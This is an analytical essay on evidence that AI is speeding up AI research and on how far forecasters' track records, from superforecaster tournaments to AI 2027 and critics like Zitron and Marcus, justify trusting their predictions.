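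Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic's statements have also varied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a doubling. In an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

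The number two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 hardly matters for a forecast. It matters much more that the estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which models were already improving fastest.

A measure that didn't use benchmarks would be a helpful check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would not show an acceleration that came from that later training.

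### Google DeepMind's evidence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

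Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

| | METR on Anthropic | Google's October report | Kavukcuoglu in November |
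|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Growth of a capability index against an earlier period, plus interviews and internal data | Growth of an internal capability index, plus human involvement in code changes | His own judgement, with no measured speed-up |
| Pace | About twice as fast | Steady | Recent gains, no rate given |
| Role of AI | Probably most of the acceleration | Parts of the work, with humans involved | A major factor |

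METR and Google used similar methods and got different results, but for different companies, so both can be right. If Anthropic sped up and Google didn't, the acceleration across all developers combined would be smaller than at Anthropic alone, which is what METR found. The companies' indexes may also differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

Google's report compares the pace of progress with the past pace, while Kavukcuoglu's remark about AI's contribution compares it with what the pace would have been without AI. Suppose research is getting harder, so that without AI the pace would have dropped to 70% of what it was. If AI makes the work go 1.4 times as fast, the pace is 98% of what it was. The index then rises almost as fast as before, even though AI is a major factor.

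Steady progress is therefore weaker evidence against the research loop than it seems. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence for the loop, because a company selling AI has reason to praise AI's contribution and he gave no figure that anyone could check. Google's report might have understated the effect, because rapid self-improvement is one of the dangers such reports are supposed to detect and a company has reason to play it down. METR's estimate deserves more weight than either company's account, though it applies only to Anthropic.

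### Whether the research loop speeds itself up

A doubling of the pace would bring every forecast closer, but it could happen once and never again. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model has to speed up research by more than the next improvement has become harder:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × growth in difficulty ÷ growth in speed

Suppose the last generation took 12 months and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the next three will take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, they will take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, even though each model speeds up research by the same factor.

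METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument depends mostly on that condition. One measured acceleration shows that the pace has changed, but estimating whether it compounds would require comparing several generations, and the causes of the measured acceleration changed partway through.

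The best evidence for a remaining bottleneck comes from an Epoch AI test in which agents had to discover a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes, and gave the task to models that had never seen the paper. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the improvement from the human method. The test covered only one discovery, and the agents didn't have the months that human researchers often spend on a project. But the result suggests that AI has sped up coding far more than the search for ideas, which by Amdahl's law would limit how much research as a whole speeds up.

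The research loop also depends on the commercial loop. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up progress about 1.6 times a year even if AI gets no better at research. If investors withdrew, computing power would contribute less to progress, and better AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips.

### Which uses feed back into progress

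A tool's value to its user can differ from its contribution to later models. Through the commercial loop, a use contributes only to the extent that it brings money to a company that develops AI or persuades investors to fund one. Casey Newton's website saved him almost $200 a year, but Anthropic receives only what he pays for Claude. Someone who gets great value from a free model may cost its developer money. When a bank uses its own special-purpose system to stop scams, almost none of the benefit reaches companies that train LLMs.

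Selling AI for office work could contribute a great deal to further improvement even if AI never did the work well enough to replace anyone, because companies already pay for tools that save time. Even the fees for a chatbot that answers the same forty questions every day can fund research into models that handle new ones.

Usefulness in AI research contributes more directly to further improvement. A model's usefulness to a few thousand researchers at the leading companies may affect the pace of progress more than its usefulness to millions of customers. The effect also depends on what the researchers use it for. Writing more code brings less and less benefit once other work becomes the bottleneck, whereas even a modest ability to choose good experiments could speed up all the work that depends on that choice. Reports that AI now writes most of a company's code are therefore weaker evidence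 of acceleration than they seem.

Both loops more clearly affect how fast AI improves than how far it can improve. More money and faster research would have brought jet engines to their top speed sooner without raising it. The loops could raise AI's limit only by helping to find a better method, and the poor results in Epoch AI's test suggest that humans still do most of the work of finding one.

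## Whether success vindicates the forecasters

People who find the evidence about AI's future hard to judge can look instead at who predicted its present abilities. If some forecasters correctly predicted years ago that today's tools would work, perhaps their forecasts of what comes next deserve more trust.

Dylan Matthews, a former Vox writer, changed his mind for this reason. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he recalls a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He was dismayed by how much they talked about AI, and wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might distract them from helping the world's poorest people. Eleven years later he considers it extremely obvious that he was wrong, and he trusts the people who made those predictions "much, much more". He admits that trusting them is a blunt rule,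 since they disagree with each other about a great deal. He now works for an organisation that funds research on AI safety. His change of mind is modest, though. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them outright.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a weaker conclusion from a similar experience. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that he accepted the evidence once he saw it and took a job at OpenAI, but that it was still not clear where things were headed.

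### When a correct prediction earns trust

A correct prediction is good evidence for a forecaster's longer-range forecasts if the forecaster made it in advance, rivals expected something else, and the prediction and the longer-range forecasts follow from the same theory.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, meets the requirement about timing because he wrote a scenario in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the scenario has held up surprisingly well.

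Disagreement matters because a prediction that everyone shares gives no reason to trust one forecaster over another. Suppose an optimist gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025 and a sceptic gave it 0.1%. It did not arrive, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 99.9 ÷ 95, or about 1.05, which is almost no reason to trust the sceptic more. If the optimist had given AGI a 90% chance, the ratio would have been about 10.

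It is harder to tell whether two forecasts come from the same theory. Many optimists believe that larger models with more training will keep getting better, and that AI will then take over AI research and improve explosively. Today's tools support the first belief and so make the whole forecast more probable, but they may not change the chance that successful scaling leads to explosive improvement.

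Successful forecasts also have to be judged alongside failed ones. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right, and that person may look gifted to anyone who never hears about the others. A single forecaster's record can mislead in the same way if people hear only about the successes. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responded to this problem, saying that newcomers knew about Eliezer Yudkowsky's contributions but tended not to know about his earlier dramatic and apparently overconfident beliefs about technology.

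### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concludes that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

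Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey that Todd joined in August 2025. They include these:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
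| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low. He was closer on the time horizon, and his forecast that people would use AI for 12% of work tasks by 2027 could still come true. Forecasters also underestimated revenue.

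Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in which a panel forecast the time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the horizon had already reached the level that forecasters expected in December.

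Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has roughly doubled its odds, and the same gain would take it from 10% to about 18%, but Todd had expected about 12%.

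These misses are less independent than they look. If forecasters assumed that progress would return to its slower rate, that one mistake would have made them wrong about mathematics, programming and the time horizon all at once. The table is therefore strong evidence that people underestimated the recent pace, but it doesn't provide four separate reasons to expect them to underestimate progress over the next few years.

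Some forecasts were too high. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected models to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have allowed six to 18. By that rule, AGI "in two years" would mean AGI in two to six. But Todd derived the rule from short-term forecasts that could mostly come true through more of the same progress. The rule would fail for AGI if present methods lack something essential.

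### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the Forecasting Research Institute began a more formal test, a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted events connected with risks to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, the participants worked in stages for four months and had incentives to explain their forecasts persuasively as well as to be accurate.

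By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
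| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Both groups were surprised, but the experts less so. Dividing 8.6 by 2.3 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour that view by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they aren't, because faster progress in language models would raise every score in the table. The true ratio is between 3.7 and 65, probably much nearer 3.7.

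The same tournament shows why people shouldn't always side with whoever expects technology to advance faster. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' forecast was almost twice as high as the superforecasters'. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

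The institute also found that people who forecast the near future well did not have distinctive views about the long run. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament's best forecasters disagreed about AI's dangers, so their accuracy does not settle that argument.

That weakens the argument from track records but does not defeat it. Most of the questions were not about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may reveal little about someone's understanding of language models. The long-run questions were also about catastrophe, which depends on how people respond to AI as well as on how capable it becomes. A better test would compare forecasters' accuracy about AI in the 2020s with their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom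 will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave a 9% chance.

Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that extended existing trends. Someone who correctly predicted the progress of the past few years may therefore have just extended the trend, without any special insight. That method works well until the trend changes, which is when the person's good record would be least helpful.

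Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI. In the spring 2026 survey, their median date for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median and nine years earlier than the public's. This change is a good reason not to dismiss their present predictions, even if those they made in 2022 were poor.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Researchers made their largest known forecasting error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

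OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The researchers had expected this to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, on 20 November.

Between those two proofs, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown:

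- 63% of the problems are fully solved, and another 27% are solved in special cases.
- 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs.
- 21% are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs.
- Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000.

They also note that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs.

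Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes several proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. He says he knows of no direct practical uses for any of the results, though he expects that some of the ideas would find uses once people understood them. The results show a huge gain in capability that has not yet proved useful outside mathematics.

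Mathematicians were as surprised as the AI researchers. Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025.

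Few people had predicted this. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and the median expert on the panel had given it 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a median of 60% for 2040, which included problems that AI only substantially helped to solve. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt did predict this kind of progress in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

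Schmidt deserves credit for that, and forecasters who expected mathematics to take decades should widen the range of dates they consider for other advances. But they don't all need to bring their AGI forecasts forward by 28 years. If mathematics advanced so fast because computers can check proofs, progress should be slower in work that is harder to check.

Researcher surveys were unstable even before these results. Sarma and colleagues report researchers' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a survey one year later. The answers also depend substantially on how the question is worded. A median that moves 13 years in one year is a poor guide to the date, so neither sceptics nor optimists can rely on it.

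### Optimists' misses

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Image analysis did improve a lot, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton's forecast about image analysis was therefore a poor guide to whether hospitals would still need radiologists.

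Driverless cars also took longer than predicted. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. Even *AI video isn't perfect yet. So what?*, which defends AI against impatient critics, expresses sympathy for people who doubted driverless cars, because the cars had seemed "almost there" for so long. Waymo's service shows that the goal was achievable, but also that a working demonstration can be far from a product that works everywhere.

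Company leaders have also had trouble forecasting job losses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since admitted that he may have overestimated how quickly they would disappear. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to count it as a miss. But Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

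In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks the public predictions it considers the loudest. By September 2026 it had graded five, and only the forecast of the Olympiad gold medal counted as a success. It graded the other four as failures: Hinton's forecast, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

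The Ledger's one success in five forecasts seems to contradict Todd's finding that almost everyone was too cautious. The difference comes partly from how each chose forecasts, since highly publicized predictions are usually extreme and survey medians rarely are. Also, most of Todd's examples concern models' performance on tests, while three of the Ledger's four failures concern what AI would do in workplaces, where cost, checking, habit and the law all cause delay.

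Judging forecasts by a strict deadline also treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. Coding agents became popular within months of the end of 2025, and AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies. Altman's and Amodei's predictions were too early by something like Todd's factor of up to three. Musk's prediction about superhuman AI was much further off.

### The record of *AI 2027*

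In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made an unusually detailed forecast, describing month by month how AI might automate AI research and then become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Critics who treat the scenario as a firm promise for that year therefore misread the forecast.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was on pace by one version of their forecast and at two-thirds of the pace by another. There were two versions because the graph they originally published contained an error.

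A slower pace stretches the scenario's dates like this:

time until an event = time in the scenario ÷ pace

The scenario's 2027 events take place between 21 and 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take place between about 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

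Later data matched the scenario more closely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had also been moving his own forecast earlier. At the start of the year, his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers was late 2029. It was mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and November 2027 by August.

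METR's report on Anthropic then changed their assessment again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They all now think that AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

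This record is impressive, but it supports the new forecast less than it seems to. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, so the result counts against the model, even if its supporters welcome it. The scenario they wrote in 2025 came closer than the model they built afterwards, and they haven't firmly established why the model was wrong. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess, which Tadepalli disputes, about how much of the acceleration AI caused. No one has yet observed the explosion itself, so the most important part of the forecast is untested.

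### Zitron and Marcus

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, has become one of the most widely quoted critics of AI. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), describes Zitron's default position as more or less that AI has little use. Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google, went through Zitron's predictions.

Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines one of them in detail. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were also forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. All three increased both revenue and operating profit by at least 15% in 2025. Zitron's evidence about Meta included an outside company's estimates that Facebook's users had fallen. Luu considers such estimates very unreliable, and Meta's own figures showed no lasting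 decline.

Luu found more wrong predictions up to November 2025. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that most of the later ones he saw either could not be proved false or had not come due. Luu doesn't think a bad record is enough to discredit someone, because good reasoning sometimes leads to wrong predictions, and a person can be right every time for bad reasons. His main complaint is that Zitron's numbers don't connect to a coherent argument. Luu is unlikely to be favouring optimists, since he reviewed well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and found both the results and the reasoning generally wrong.

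By his own count, Marcus has a much better record, with 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 correct. AGI did not arrive, GPT-5 disappointed people, and models still made things up. No system had solved more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

Some of these predictions are easy to check, but others depend on who is judging. Marcus counted agents as unreliable and GPT-5 as underwhelming, though GPT-5 continues the earlier trend on the combined benchmark scale. Others were safe. *AI 2027* didn't predict AGI in 2025 either, so the absence of AGI that year hardly favours Marcus over Kokotajlo, though it does favour him over Musk. Marcus expected to do worse in 2026, because he thought the field was becoming more open to new ideas.

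Zitron was wrong about how useful AI is, because people get a great deal of value from tools he thought had little. Musk was right that AI would be very useful but wrong about the date of AGI. Someone who dismissed AI altogether in 2024 would have been wrong about the tools but right that no AI smarter than the smartest human would exist a year later. Zitron's mistakes are therefore not evidence for Musk's dates, and Musk's missed date doesn't change how useful tools like Claude Code are.

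### Right about direction

The philosopher Dan Williams discusses optimists who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world very soon afterwards. Each of these claims, he writes, combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He thinks the optimists are right about the direction but may be wrong about the speed and scale. AI might improve itself more slowly than they expect, remain better at some things than others, and change society gradually.

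He has several reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary events are rare and need extraordinary evidence. But he admits that no sceptical argument he knows is decisive, and that responsible sceptics must accept that the optimists might be right about everything. He also thinks that being right about direction matters a lot, even if the changes take longer.

The forecasting records support the sceptic about change in the world, which Hinton and Musk predicted much too early. On tests of capability, however, most forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, and even *AI 2027* predicted progress only a little faster than what happened. A sceptic who accepts these records should mostly doubt how quickly capable models will affect the world, or how quickly AI will improve at abilities that the tests don't measure.

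Direction is also the easiest part of a forecast to get right. Hinton could say he was right about the direction of radiology, and Musk could say the same about driverless cars, because a claim about direction alone has no deadline. Forecasters who name a date and a measurable result take a much larger risk of being wrong, so they earn more trust when they are right.
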